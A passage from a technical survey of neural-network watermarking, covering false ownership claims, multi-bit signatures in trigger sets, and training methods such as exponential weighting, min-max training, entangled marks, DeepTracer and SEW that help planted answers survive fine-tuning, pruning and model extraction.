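| CIFAR-10 classifier | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 23.5% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
| Amazon's Rekognition face service | 42.4% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

At the mixed threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three tasks. The main exception at the strictest threshold was the encoder scheme of Li and Zhang. For that scheme, the judge would demand all 100 matches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and few altered copies would produce that many.

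The attack takes little computing time. Generating the triggers for the CIFAR-10 claim took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, plus 18 minutes to train each of ten helper models. The accuser's own model can also be less accurate than the suspect's. A model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86.3% accuracy under every scheme's mixed threshold. The accuser hardly needs an attack against frontier stitching, because that scheme's triggers have correct labels and any accurate model will match them.

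Fingerprinting methods, which plant nothing in the model, have the same problem. *FIT-Print* registered fraudulent test inputs against three of them, which then rated independent models at least as close to the accuser's model as genuine copies. *SWAP* (2025), a watermark for soft prompts (learned inputs that adapt an image-and-text model to a task), also treats pre-registered false claims as one of the main threats.

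*MeMark* notes that registering many keys raises an accuser's chance of matching somebody's model by luck. With a threshold of 28 matches out of 100, someone who registered a million random trigger sets would have about a 30% chance that at least one passed on a given ten-class model. A registry could limit this by charging for each entry or by showing the judge how many entries a claimant has made.

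### How a judge could respond

Liu and colleagues' most practical suggestion is for the judge to train several independent models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If they all look stolen, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser might file repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave, so the judge would have to limit disputes or charge for them. Training such models is easy for small photographs but could be very expensive for a large modern model.

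This check also depends on time stamps. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a time-stamped commitment, and most of the schemes they surveyed do not explicitly require one. Without a time-stamped commitment, an accuser can query the suspect model directly and make adversarial examples that work only on that model. The judge's independent models would produce different outputs on those examples, so the false claim would look genuine.

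The judge could instead choose the triggers and give them to the owner to plant. The accuser could then no longer pick convenient pictures, but the judge would have to be involved every time anyone releases a model, even if no dispute follows. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the marking procedure would not be enough, because the accuser can choose adversarial pictures before the steps the proof covers.

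Model builders could also protect themselves with *adversarial training*, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false claim's match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the mixed threshold of 29.0% for Adi and colleagues' scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times longer than usual. It seems unfair to expect innocent developers to accept lower accuracy and longer training so that others can use watermarks.

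Lee and colleagues' demand for an unmarked original does not help here, since the accuser has trained real models and can probably supply one.

### Triggers the claimant cannot choose freely

If false claims depend on choosing convenient triggers, a scheme can restrict the choice, but restricting only the labels is not enough. Liu and colleagues also attacked DAWN, in which a prediction service deliberately gives wrong answers to a few customer queries and uses a secret key to determine those answers. The accuser made adversarial examples aimed at the labels the key required, and an independent CIFAR-10 classifier gave the required label for 69.3% of them.

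*ChainMarks*, by Choi and colleagues, restricts both the triggers and their labels by linking the triggers in a hash chain and basing the labels on a signature. An attacker can still alter a picture until the model gives the right label, but the altered picture will no longer be the hash of its neighbour. The attacker cannot make the search satisfy the chain as well, because a hash function provides no gradient to follow. The ambiguity attack that defeated the four older designs failed against *ChainMarks*. The attack's success against Adi and colleagues' design counts only if the judge ignores their commitments, because counterfeit triggers found after the theft would not match them.

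An attacker can still guess keys and count the matches. Choi and colleagues calculate that a random key has about a 2 in a trillion chance of getting 14 or more matches out of 100 on their CIFAR-10 classifier, and conclude that 14 matches are enough to establish ownership. Random labels require 28 matches, twice as many, at a threshold of one in a million.

Their calculation assumes an average of ten matches, which holds only if the signature contains each label about equally often. Because their classifier puts nearly all random inputs in one class, almost any key will produce about 14 matches if that class appears 14 times among the 100 labels. About one in eight random sequences of 100 labels contains a given class at least 14 times. Choi and colleagues allow the signature to be a hash of the owner's name, so a dishonest claimant could try different spellings until the hash contained that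 class often enough.

At a threshold of 28, someone varying both the key and the spelling would need about three million tries on average. Each try takes 100 classifications, so the search is feasible for anyone with a copy of a small model. The chain rules out the efficient attack, but the owner still needs a time stamp to rule out this slower search.

Another weakness is that a revealed part of the chain becomes reusable evidence. *Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* (2026) instead generates new triggers for every test. The procedure starts with two ordinary photographs:

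1. Rearrange the red, green and blue channels of one photograph in all six possible orders, and blend each version equally with the other photograph.
2. For each of the six blends, hash the secret key together with the blend's average colours to get the positions of 16 white pixels.
3. Add up the coordinates of those pixels and use the remainder after division by the number of classes to determine the label.

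A group counts as a match only if the model labels all six pictures correctly. During training, the owner also teaches the model not to give the planted labels to pictures made with wrong keys. On CIFAR-10, this step reduced the share of wrong-key groups that counted as matches from 58% to zero.

To test the effect of a leak, the researchers gave an attacker all the pictures from an earlier verification. On CIFAR-10, the genuine evidence of an older hash-chain scheme matched in 98% of groups, and so did the same evidence when replayed after the leak. In the new scheme, the judge could ask for triggers built from fresh photographs. The real key then matched every group, while the attacker, who copied the old pixel positions and labels, matched none. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts each guess to the model's earlier answers.

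The scheme has a larger limitation as evidence of theft. The owner stores the watermark in a small add-on to the network and loads it only for verification, so that ordinary customers get the unmarked model. A thief who copies only that model gets no watermark, and neither does someone who trains a new model on the service's answers. A successful test with the add-on is also weak evidence of who trained the underlying model, since anyone with the weights could probably train a similar add-on using their own key.

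## Trigger sets that spell out an owner's signature

The company in the earlier example drew its 100 labels at random, but it could instead choose labels that encode a message. With ten classes, for instance, each label could stand for one digit of a serial number. The result is a multi-bit watermark, and researchers usually call the message a signature.

### How much a trigger set can carry

A choice among C classes conveys at most log₂ C bits. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an eight-class classifier, where each answer stands for three bits. With ten classes, a trigger carries at most 3.32 bits, so 100 triggers carry up to 332 bits.

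An altered copy delivers less. Li and colleagues treat a watermark as a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line. The owner sends a message by training the model, the thief's changes corrupt it, and the judge reads whatever arrives. The channel's *capacity* is the most information that can get through reliably. Suppose a share p of the answers change, and the wrong answers spread evenly over the other labels. The capacity per trigger is then

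log₂ C − H(p) − p log₂(C − 1), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The term H(p) is the information lost because the judge doesn't know which answers are wrong. The last term is the information lost because a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one. If 60% of the answers survive on a ten-class model, p is 0.4 and the capacity is 3.32 − 0.97 − 1.27 = 1.08 bits per trigger. A hundred triggers then carry 108 bits, too few for a 128-bit signature.

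The table compares this capacity with the evidence that the same answers give when the owner only counts matches with random labels.

| Planted answers returned, out of 100 | Capacity | Chance that an independent model matches as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 332 bits | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 80 | 197 bits | 7 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 60 | 108 bits | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 40 | 45 bits | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 20 | 6 bits | 0.2% |

A long message therefore becomes unreadable well before the evidence of copying disappears.

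Identifying which customer leaked a model takes far fewer than 128 bits, since 20 bits can distinguish a million customers. The owner could use the same pictures for everyone but draw a separate list of random labels for each customer, then look for the list that best fits the suspect model's answers. If the leaked copy still gives 31 of its 100 planted answers, the chance that any of a million other customers' lists fits as well is about 0.6%. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar design, which generates each user's labels from that user's secret key.

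### Correcting wrong answers

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the reader can recover it even if some bits are wrong. The simplest code repeats each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If 10% of the planted bits flip at random, the vote reduces the error rate to 2.8%, but the message takes up three times as much space.

More efficient codes make each planted bit depend on several bits of the message. Their valid strings all differ in many positions, and the reader picks the valid string closest to the one received. If any two valid strings differ in at least five positions, the reader can correct up to two wrong bits. One standard code, a shortened BCH code, turns an 18-bit customer number into 28 planted bits. It can serve about 262,000 customers, compared with 268 million for 28 bits without error correction.

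The owner has to choose a code before knowing how much a thief will damage the message. Li and colleagues estimate this by attacking the marked model themselves. They train it to give a different message on the same triggers, as a thief who had learned the key might, and record how many bits flip as the model's performance falls. The result is an upper limit on capacity, because another attack might flip more bits for the same loss of performance. A longer string tolerates more errors, but planting it lowers the model's accuracy more. They therefore recommend the shortest string that a thief could not erase without making the model too poor to be worth protecting.

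Repeating the same queries doesn't help if the altered copy gives the same wrong answers every time. Li and colleagues instead have the judge make small random changes to the suspect model's weights, read the message after each change, and take a majority vote on every bit. This requires access to the weights, but they also offer a black-box variant.

Codes can also help an owner read a watermark stored inside the network. A thief can disrupt such a mark by shuffling a layer's units, called neurons, without changing the network's answers. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) restores their order using their responses to a series of triggers. Each trigger supplies one position in a neuron's identifying code, and error correction allows the code to identify the neuron even if some responses change.

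### BlackMarks: one bit from two groups of classes

*BlackMarks* (2019), which presents itself as the first complete multi-bit scheme for black-box access, came from the group that had compared the three founding schemes. As Lukas and colleagues describe it, the owner does the following:

1. Sort the classes into two groups according to how similar the unmarked model's outputs for them are. An answer from one group means 0, and an answer from the other means 1.
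2. Take ordinary images from one group and alter them slightly until the model assigns them to the other.
3. Fine-tune the model on these triggers, with an extra training term that penalises answers from the wrong group for each bit of the signature.

To read the signature, the owner sends the trigger images to the model and notes which group each answer belongs to. Each trigger carries one bit, so 100 triggers carry 100 bits on a ten-class model, compared with about 332 if each class encoded a different value. But with groups, an answer can change to another class in the same group without changing the bit.

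That advantage is limited if wrong answers spread evenly across the other classes. With two groups of five classes and 60% of the answers intact, about 22% of the bits are wrong, and 100 triggers can carry only about 24 bits, compared with about 108 when reading the exact classes. Grouping discards information, so it can't raise the capacity, but it makes decoding simple and works best when altered answers tend to stay among similar classes.

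*BlackMarks* embedded signatures of 20 to 50 bits and read them without error after fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues found that embedding the mark lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also found that it could be removed on CIFAR-10 with negligible computation. On ImageNet, the mark survived ordinary model extraction but not extraction combined with adversarial training.

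Another weakness is that unmarked models can falsely match the signature. *BlackMarks* reports bit error rates as low as 0.02 for some unmarked models, equivalent to one wrong bit in a 50-bit signature. The coin-flip test would accept 59 matches out of 100, but Lukas and colleagues had to require as many as 63 on CIFAR-10 and 81 on ImageNet. As with frontier stitching, this is probably because adversarial examples carry over to other networks. *BlackMarks* includes a step to reduce this effect, but the ImageNet threshold suggests that much of it remains.

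### Hot-Swap MarkBoard: one trigger pattern per bit

Giving each customer a different signature requires a different model for each customer. *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications* (Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens) addresses models that run on customers' own devices, where someone could extract them. Its method requires separate fine-tuning for each signature. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that marking 100,000 copies of an image classifier that way would take 54 days. Its own scheme took about an hour because it assembles each copy from parts that the owner trains only once.

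The parts belong to a small add-on to a finished model, whose original weights stay fixed. The add-on has one branch for each bit of the signature, and the owner trains two versions of every branch. The clean version learns only the ordinary task. The marked version also learns to give a planted answer to one particular trigger pattern. A customer's copy contains the marked version of branch i if bit i of the signature is 1, and the clean version if it is 0:

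W = W₀ + Σ ωᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) BᵢA + sᵢ B̃ᵢA]

Here W₀ denotes the original weights, sᵢ is the customer's bit, and BᵢA and B̃ᵢA are the clean and marked versions of the branch. A small routing network sets ωᵢ, the share each branch contributes. The network blends the branches for ordinary inputs but should use only branch i when it detects pattern i. When Zhang and colleagues left out the training that teaches this routing, changing one branch made every bit unreadable. They also train the two versions of each branch to behave alike on ordinary inputs. Without that step, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 68.6%.

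The owner reads a bit by sending several inputs that carry that bit's pattern and checking whether the planted answer appears often enough. In the image classifiers, each pattern was a rectangle of noise in a fixed position. In the language models, short strings such as "##" triggered the answer "Yes." When the picture being edited contained a pattern, the image generator hid a message in the result that a separate decoder could read.

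Zhang and colleagues read 10-bit signatures from 1,000 copies without error on all three kinds of task, and signatures of up to 28 bits also identified every copy. The 10-bit signatures reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 0.27 to 0.45 percentage points and hardly changed the language models' test scores. After further training on 30% of the original data, the owner could still read more than 99% of the bits correctly. Pruning caused no bit errors in the classifiers until they had become useless. In the image generator, pruning more than 20% of the weights reduced bit accuracy to about 80%, but it also ruined the images.

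Those 10-bit signatures are too short to allow error correction. The scheme excludes the all-0 and all-1 strings, which leaves 1,022 signatures for 1,000 customers, so almost any misread signature would match another customer's. If each bit were read correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, about one signature in ten would contain an error. A longer signature with an error-correcting code would reduce the risk of accusing the wrong customer.

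A 0 means only that a planted answer is missing, as it would be in an independent model. Only the 1s are therefore evidence of copying, and a customer's copy is weakly marked if its signature contains just one or two of them.

Customers might also combine their copies to hide who leaked the model. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues add a different random matrix to each copy's base weights and subtract it from the branch added to those weights. The two changes cancel within a copy, but not when someone moves a branch to another copy. Swapping branches this way cut a classifier's accuracy from 78% to 50%. However, two customers could cancel the random matrices by first adding their branches to their own base weights. They could then see which branches differed and perhaps mix them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this attack.

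### WGLE: a message without wrong answers

Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items, such as research papers connected by citations. Each item, or node, has a list of features, and the network uses those of its neighbours as well as its own to classify it. Li and Liu (2025), in *WGLE*, store a message in the relationships between the network's predictions for linked nodes. For a link between nodes u and v they calculate

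cos(ŷᵤ, ŷᵥ) − cos(xᵤ, xᵥ)

where x is a node's features and ŷ is its predicted class probabilities, after a rescaling that makes small differences easier to compare. A positive result means 1, and a negative result means 0.

Suppose two linked papers have a feature similarity of 0.30 and a prediction similarity of 0.28. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.02, so the link encodes a 0. To encode a 1, the owner trains the network until the prediction similarity rises to 0.33, for example. The network can still classify both papers correctly, so the watermark doesn't need a backdoor.

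Li and Liu select 200 links whose values are already close to zero, preferring links between nodes of different classes. They then fine-tune the network on its ordinary task and the message together. The owner can read all 200 bits by submitting the graph in a single query, but only if the service returns probabilities and not just class names.

When the owner used the original training graph for this query, accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points across six models, and by 5.8 on the smallest graph. Using an artificial graph reduced the average drop to 0.28 points. Longer messages interfered more with the real task. On the smallest graph, lengthening the message from 20 to 200 bits raised the network's prediction error, measured by its training loss function, from 1.80 to 4.17.

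The test requires 150 of 200 bits to match. A random message reaches that number with probability 7.7 × 10⁻¹³. The verifier compares the result with every registered message, but even with a million of them, the chance of a false match stays below one in a million.

Li and Liu then extracted each model by training a new one on its outputs for 80% of the training nodes. When the message was encoded in links in the training graph, five of the six extracted models still matched 87% to 92% of its bits. At a 90% match rate, a 200-bit string can carry about 106 bits after error correction. The sixth model matched 68% and failed the test, although the chance of a single random message matching that well is less than one in a million. Like out-of-distribution image triggers, messages encoded in artificial graphs did not survive extraction but survived fine-tuning better.

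### What a readable signature adds

Li and Liu argue that multi-bit messages are harder to forge than collections of natural mistakes, but anyone who has the graph used in *WGLE* could pick 200 links whose signs already encode their own name. The owner's time-stamped commitment therefore has to cover the selected links as well as the message.

The commitment can include the owner's name, so the model doesn't need to encode it. Encoding a common type of digital signature, which is 512 bits long, in the trigger answers would take at least 155 triggers on an undamaged ten-class model and 473 if only 60% of the answers survive. A zero-bit mark with a committed key can establish ownership with far fewer.

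An owner can use a readable message to identify which copy leaked. With a separate zero-bit trigger set for each of 1,000 customers, the owner might have to send 100,000 queries to find the source. If all copies share the same 100 trigger inputs and differ only in their labels, 100 queries are enough, and a suspicious service has fewer chances to notice them. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* needs several inputs for each pattern. At 20 inputs per pattern, a 28-bit signature takes 560 queries.

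Using the same inputs for every copy also makes them more valuable to thieves, because if the owner reveals them in a dispute over one copy, the holders of all the other copies learn which queries to block.

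## Training methods that make the planted answers last

Thieves often fine-tune, prune or extract the models they steal, and each of these can erase planted answers. Ordinary training teaches a network the planted answers but doesn't make them hard to erase. Since 2019, researchers have developed ways to embed the watermark so that more of it survives.

### Why planted answers fade

A network can keep its planted answers largely separate from the skills its real task requires. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) trained a small digit classifier with a hidden layer of 32 neurons, using a white square in the corner as the trigger. Digits with the square activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. Because of this separation, an owner can add a mark and a thief can remove it with little loss of accuracy.

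Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, measured how far a network's weights have to move before the mark disappears. They treated the weights as a single vector and expressed each distance as a fraction of that vector's length. Forty fine-tuning updates moved a marked classifier by 0.14 and removed most of its planted answers, while its accuracy stayed high. Moving the weights by 0.03 in the direction that damages the mark fastest brought trigger recall close to zero. Many networks with weights close to those of a marked network therefore do the real task equally well but carry no mark.

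### Relying on the largest weights

In *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, Namba and Sakuma (2019) wanted triggers that a suspicious service could not recognise. They built a filter that rebuilds each query with an autoencoder and flags the query if the picture or the classifier's answer changes a lot. On CIFAR-10, the filter caught at least 98% of triggers with added words, symbols or noise. Namba and Sakuma therefore used 30 unaltered training photographs with random wrong labels, which the filter cannot distinguish from ordinary queries. But in early trials, pruning or retraining quickly erased these planted answers.

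Their remedy is *exponential weighting*. While embedding the mark, the network replaces each weight θᵢ in a layer with

θᵢ · exp(T|θᵢ|) / maxⱼ exp(T|θⱼ|)

where the maximum is over the weights in the same layer and T sets the strength of the effect. With T = 2, the value Namba and Sakuma used, a layer's largest weight stays the same. If that weight is 1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.18 and a weight of 0.1 to 0.017.

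The owner first trains the network normally, then switches on this transformation and trains further on the ordinary data and the triggers. The network has to learn the planted answers using mostly its large weights. Pruning deletes the smallest weights, which now contribute very little, and small changes from fine-tuning should matter less. But the effect is weak when all the weights in a layer are small. If the largest is 0.1, the transformation reduces a weight of 0.05 by only about 10%.

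Namba and Sakuma tested the scheme on handwritten digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave the thief 1% to 10% as much data as the full training set and chose the pruning rate that damaged the mark most while lowering accuracy by at most ten points. With 20 queries, the owner could still perfectly separate the marked network from an unmarked one on all four datasets, after either pruning or filtering. None of the nine earlier trigger designs did this in every case.

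If a marked copy gives more of the planted wrong answers than an unmarked network, that is weak evidence that the watermark lasts. An unmarked network gives few of those answers, so the copy could lose many of them and still score higher.

The method also adds the mark to an already trained network, although Adi and colleagues found that marks last longer when they are trained in from the start.

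### Repairing the mark at nearby weights

Gan and colleagues look for nearby weights at which the mark fails and train the network to give the planted answers there too. Their training objective is

min over θ of [ L(θ, ordinary data) + α · max over δ of L(θ + δ, triggers) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖

Here L is the average error and δ is a change to the weights. The inner maximum looks for the change that damages the planted answers most, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to withstand it. An exact search would be infeasible, so each update uses a single step:

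1. Compute the gradient of the error on a batch of ordinary images.
2. Compute the gradient of the error on a batch of triggers, and move the weights a distance of ε‖θ‖ in that direction.
3. At the new weights, compute the gradient that would restore the planted answers.
4. Return to the original weights and update them using the gradients from steps 1 and 3.

On CIFAR-10 they set ε to 0.02, so the search reaches 2% of the weights' overall length.

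The first version made the mark less durable. Gan and colleagues traced the problem to the averages in batch normalisation. The owner was repairing the mark with averages from triggers, but a thief fine-tunes with averages from ordinary images. The researchers fixed this by normalising the triggers with averages from an ordinary batch. With printed-text triggers, mean recall after six removal attacks was 40% for ordinary marking, 17% for the first version and 90% for the corrected one.

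Their tests were harsher than those of Adi and colleagues. The thief had a fifth of the original training data and fine-tuned at an initial learning rate of 0.05, 50 times the rate in the earlier tests. The other attacks included pruning and attempts to reconstruct the trigger. The table shows the average recall left after all six attacks on CIFAR-10. The "noise-trained" column gives results for the training procedure used in the certified marks described below.

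| Trigger design | Ordinary marking | Exponential weighting | Noise-trained | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text | 40% | 48% | 31% | 90% |
| Noise pattern | 14% | 13% | 2% | 54% |
| Unrelated house numbers | 24% | 49% | 8% | 94% |

The advantage of min-max training held for four other planted classes, where it kept 80% to 95% of the planted answers on average, compared with 10% to 33% for ordinary marking. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it kept 93% with house numbers as triggers and 60% with printed text.

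The method trains against weight changes of only 0.02, yet it also helps against fine-tuning, which moves the weights much further. Gan and colleagues' plots show that the planted answers survive over a wider area, particularly in the direction that had been most damaging. They acknowledge that a real thief can change the weights by any amount as long as the model stays accurate, so surviving changes within a fixed distance is necessary but not sufficient. All the triggers in each set shared one label, so these results may not carry over to sets with random labels.

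### A guarantee for small changes

Min-max training provides no proof that the mark will survive. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried to obtain one by adding random noise to the weights.

The idea is to judge a network by the average trigger recall of many noisy copies of it. To make each copy, the judge adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Suppose this average is p. If a thief then changes the weights by a total distance of r, the new average is at least

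Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The bound holds because the noisy copies made before and after the change come from two overlapping clouds of weights. When the thief moves the centre a short way, the new cloud still covers much of the same region, and the copies in that region still give the planted answers.

If the average recall is 99%, for example, the guarantee is 91% after a change of σ, 63% after 2σ and 25% after 3σ. The bound covers every change of that size, including ones that nobody has devised yet.

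These distances are tiny compared with how far real fine-tuning moves the weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise added to them has a total length of about 3,300σ. If the noise is as long as the list of weights, then 2σ is only 0.0006 of that length. The fine-tuning that Gan and colleagues measured moved the weights by 0.14 of their length, about 230 times as far. Extending the 63% guarantee to that distance would require noise about 230 times as long as the weights, which would presumably destroy what the network had learned.

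The judge also needs the weights to make the noisy copies, so the guarantee is unavailable when the owner can only query a service. The owner can still use the training procedure, which averages the gradients from copies with increasing amounts of noise. But in tests by Gan and colleagues, marks embedded this way did not last as well as ordinary ones. The researchers used the same learning-rate schedule for every method, and it may not have suited this procedure. Researchers have since also sought certificates for image generators.

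### Entangling triggers with the real task

Someone who extracts a model trains a new network from fresh weights, so protecting the area around the original weights may not help. Jia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. For ordinary inputs between 0 and 1, it should answer "yes" if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also plants the answer "yes" whenever x₂ is −1. A network can do both by answering "yes" whenever this expression is positive:

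x₁ + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

R replaces negative numbers with zero. On ordinary inputs the expression simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the real task. When x₂ is −1, the expression equals x₁, so the network gives the planted answer. A copy trained on ordinary queries learned roughly 0.96x₁ + 1.08R(x₂) − 1. When x₂ is −1, this is at most −0.04, so the copy answers "no".

The term R(x₂ + 2) helps with both the real task and the planted answer, but the copy still lost the mark. Sharing a neuron is therefore not enough, because the features a copy learns from ordinary queries must also lead it to the planted answer.

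Jia and colleagues encourage this by training the network to represent the triggers and ordinary examples of the planted class alike. They measure how mixed the two groups are with the *soft nearest neighbour loss*:

S = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/τ) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/τ) ]

Here, xᵢ is the network's internal representation of example i. The upper sum covers the other examples j in the same group, and the lower sum covers all other examples k. The number τ controls how much distant examples count. If the groups are far apart, nearly all of an example's close neighbours come from its own group, so the fraction is close to 1 and S is close to 0. If the groups are equally large and thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and S is about 0.69.

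The full training objective subtracts this quantity at several layers, so that training rewards mixing:

L = (ordinary classification error) − κ · Σ S

A larger κ gives more weight to the mark and less to accuracy. The owner takes pictures from one class, adds a small patch where it most influences S, and labels them all as a dissimilar class. Training then alternates several ordinary batches with one batch that mixes triggers with real examples of the planted class.

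To test the method, Jia and colleagues assumed a thief who had the original training inputs and knew the network's design. The thief labelled those inputs with the marked network's answers and trained a copy on them. The recall figures below are percentage points above the rate in unmarked networks and include the spread over repeated runs.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary → entangled mark | Copy's recall, ordinary mark | Copy's recall, entangled mark |
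|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% → 98.9% | 0.3 | 65.7 ± 10.9 |
| Clothing pictures | 90.5% → 90.3% | 9.0 | 58.1 ± 13.0 |
| Clothing pictures, ResNet-18 | 91.6% → 88.3% | 5.7 | 24.6 ± 18.0 |
| Spoken words | 98.1% → 97.5% | 3.6 | 41.7 ± 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% → 85.4% | 7.8 | 18.7 ± 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% → 53.9% | 8.3 | 21.6 ± 9.8 |

Jia and colleagues calculate that the owner could establish a copy's origin with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries, even at the lowest average recall. But recall varies so much among the CIFAR-10 copies that many would give much weaker evidence. The marked CIFAR-10 network itself had learned few of the planted answers, with recall only 25.7 points above the unmarked rate.

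The results are weakest for the ResNet-18, which is also the design used in the last two rows. Its shortcuts pass each block's input directly to its output, which helps it represent triggers and ordinary pictures differently. Training it to represent them similarly made it confuse real examples of the two classes, so Jia and colleagues switched to triggers from outside the task for these networks.

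The watermark was hard to prune from an extracted copy. On clothing pictures and spoken words, pruning that reduced watermark recall below 20% also lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

### Widening the margin around each trigger

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, also use training photographs with random labels, but they enlarge the region in which each planted answer applies. For a trigger x* with planted label y*, the training objective in outline is

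min over θ of [ L(θ, ordinary data) + max over d of J(θ, x* + d, y*) ]

where J is the error on one picture and d is a small change to its pixels. The structure resembles min-max training, except that the search changes the picture and leaves the weights alone. Before each update, several steps of gradient ascent look for the nearby version of the trigger that the network is least likely to label as planted. The network then learns to give the planted label to that version too.

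A copied network's class borders fall in slightly different places, so a trigger far from any border should keep its label. Enlarging the region around the trigger that receives the planted label also makes it more likely that a thief's queries will reveal that label. The drawback is that the wrong label then covers a larger area around an ordinary photograph, where correctly labelled pictures may also fall.

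Rival researchers have found mixed results. The *DeepTracer* researchers copied a CIFAR-10 network by querying it with photographs from a large pool. The copy gave 22% of the planted answers when it learned from class probabilities and 18% when it learned only from the chosen classes. Their networks lost about ten points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 but gained almost four on CIFAR-10. Qiu and colleagues measured losses of more than five points on both datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 19.4%. They trained every scheme with the same settings, so some of that loss may come from settings that didn't suit this scheme.

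### Building triggers from the task's own classes

*DeepTracer* changes both the triggers and the training. The owner makes each trigger by shrinking photographs from four classes and arranging them in a two-by-two grid, so that it contains features a copied model needs for the real task.

To choose which classes to combine, the owner trains an unmarked network, averages its representation of each class, and sorts these averages into four clusters. Each grid contains one photograph from the class nearest the centre of each cluster. The planted label is the class to which the unmarked network assigns the lowest probability for these grids. On CIFAR-10, the method combined photographs of an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, and labelled the result "frog".

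The training objective adds a *coupling loss* to the errors on ordinary images and triggers:

L = L_task + L_trigger + 0.01 · L_within + 3 · L_between

L_within is the average squared distance between a picture's output and the average output for its assigned class. L_between penalises outputs that lie too close to the average output for any other class. Together they move the outputs for the grids closer to those for real frogs and further from those for other classes.

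The researchers then filter the triggers. They extract a copy of their marked network and keep only triggers that get the planted label from both the marked network and the copy, but not from the unmarked network. Of these, they keep the 2,000 to which the copy gives the planted label most confidently.

The table shows trigger recall in CIFAR-10 networks extracted with queries from the large pool.

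| Marking method | Copy trained on probabilities | Copy trained on chosen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | 44% | 25% |
| Entangled marks | 13% | 5% |
| Margin-based marks | 22% | 18% |
| *DeepTracer* | 99% | 75% |

Most of this advantage comes from the triggers. Without the coupling loss or the filter, a copy trained on probabilities gave 82% of the planted answers. The coupling loss raised this to 95% and the filter to 99%.

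A thief's choice of queries also affects how many of the planted answers the copy gives. In a separate test, a copy made with CIFAR-10 photographs gave 83% of them, while copies made with three collections that were more varied gave over 99%. The researchers suggest that varied photographs reveal more of the features in the grids. Varied queries may also explain why abstract pictures did better here than in experiments where the thief used only ordinary task data.

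Recall of the planted answers also depends on the copy's design. When the thief used CIFAR-10 photographs, recall fell from 83% in a copy with the original design to 42% in a DenseNet-161, a much deeper network, though the two copies were almost equally accurate. On ImageNet, extracted copies gave more than 99% of the planted answers but were only about 19% accurate on the real task, so this result is little evidence of whether the mark would last in a useful copy.

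The researchers also tested an attack by a thief who knew the four classes and the grid layout. Fine-tuning an extracted copy on similar grids with random labels reduced recall to 27%, just above the researchers' 20% threshold.

### Limiting the mark to the exact trigger

Some removal attacks begin by reconstructing the trigger. The attacker searches for a pattern that makes the network assign many different pictures to one class, then retrains the network to ignore it. A pattern similar to the owner's is usually enough for the attack to work.

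*SEW*, by Qiu and colleagues, trains the network to reject these substitutes. It uses three kinds of example:

- ordinary pictures with their correct labels;
- pictures with the secret pattern and the planted label;
- pictures with a noisy version of the pattern and their correct labels.

The loss is the usual classification error summed over all three kinds of examples. The third kind trains the network not to treat a near match as a match.

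When the noise had a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, the noisy patterns were so close to the real one that the network learned only 53% of the planted answers. At 1.0, they were too different from it to rule out useful substitutes for it. *SEW* adjusts the amount of noise every 100 updates, aiming for the level at which the network becomes unsure about ordinary pictures.

Qiu and colleagues used a patch of 6 by 6 random pixels as their trigger. On CIFAR-10, their training reduced the noise the trigger tolerated from 0.357 to 0.036. After three attacks that reconstruct the trigger, the network still gave at least 97% of the planted answers, while a network trained without the extra examples gave at most 8%. Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning removed the watermark only at settings that also ruined the model.

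Precision does not fully explain these results. An older design that gives each picture its own faint pattern tolerated just as little noise, but one of the attacks cut its recall to 4%. Exponential weighting tolerated three times as much noise and still had 89% recall after the same attack.

Qiu and colleagues left out extraction, arguing that it requires too much data and training from a thief. A narrowly defined trigger would probably do badly against extraction, because few of the thief's queries would be close enough to the trigger to reveal the planted answer. Margin-based marking widens the trigger's region for that reason, so an owner may have to choose between protection from extraction and protection from trigger reconstruction.

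### What the methods cost

The accuracy figures in this table use different baselines, because some researchers compare with unmarked networks and others with ordinary marking.

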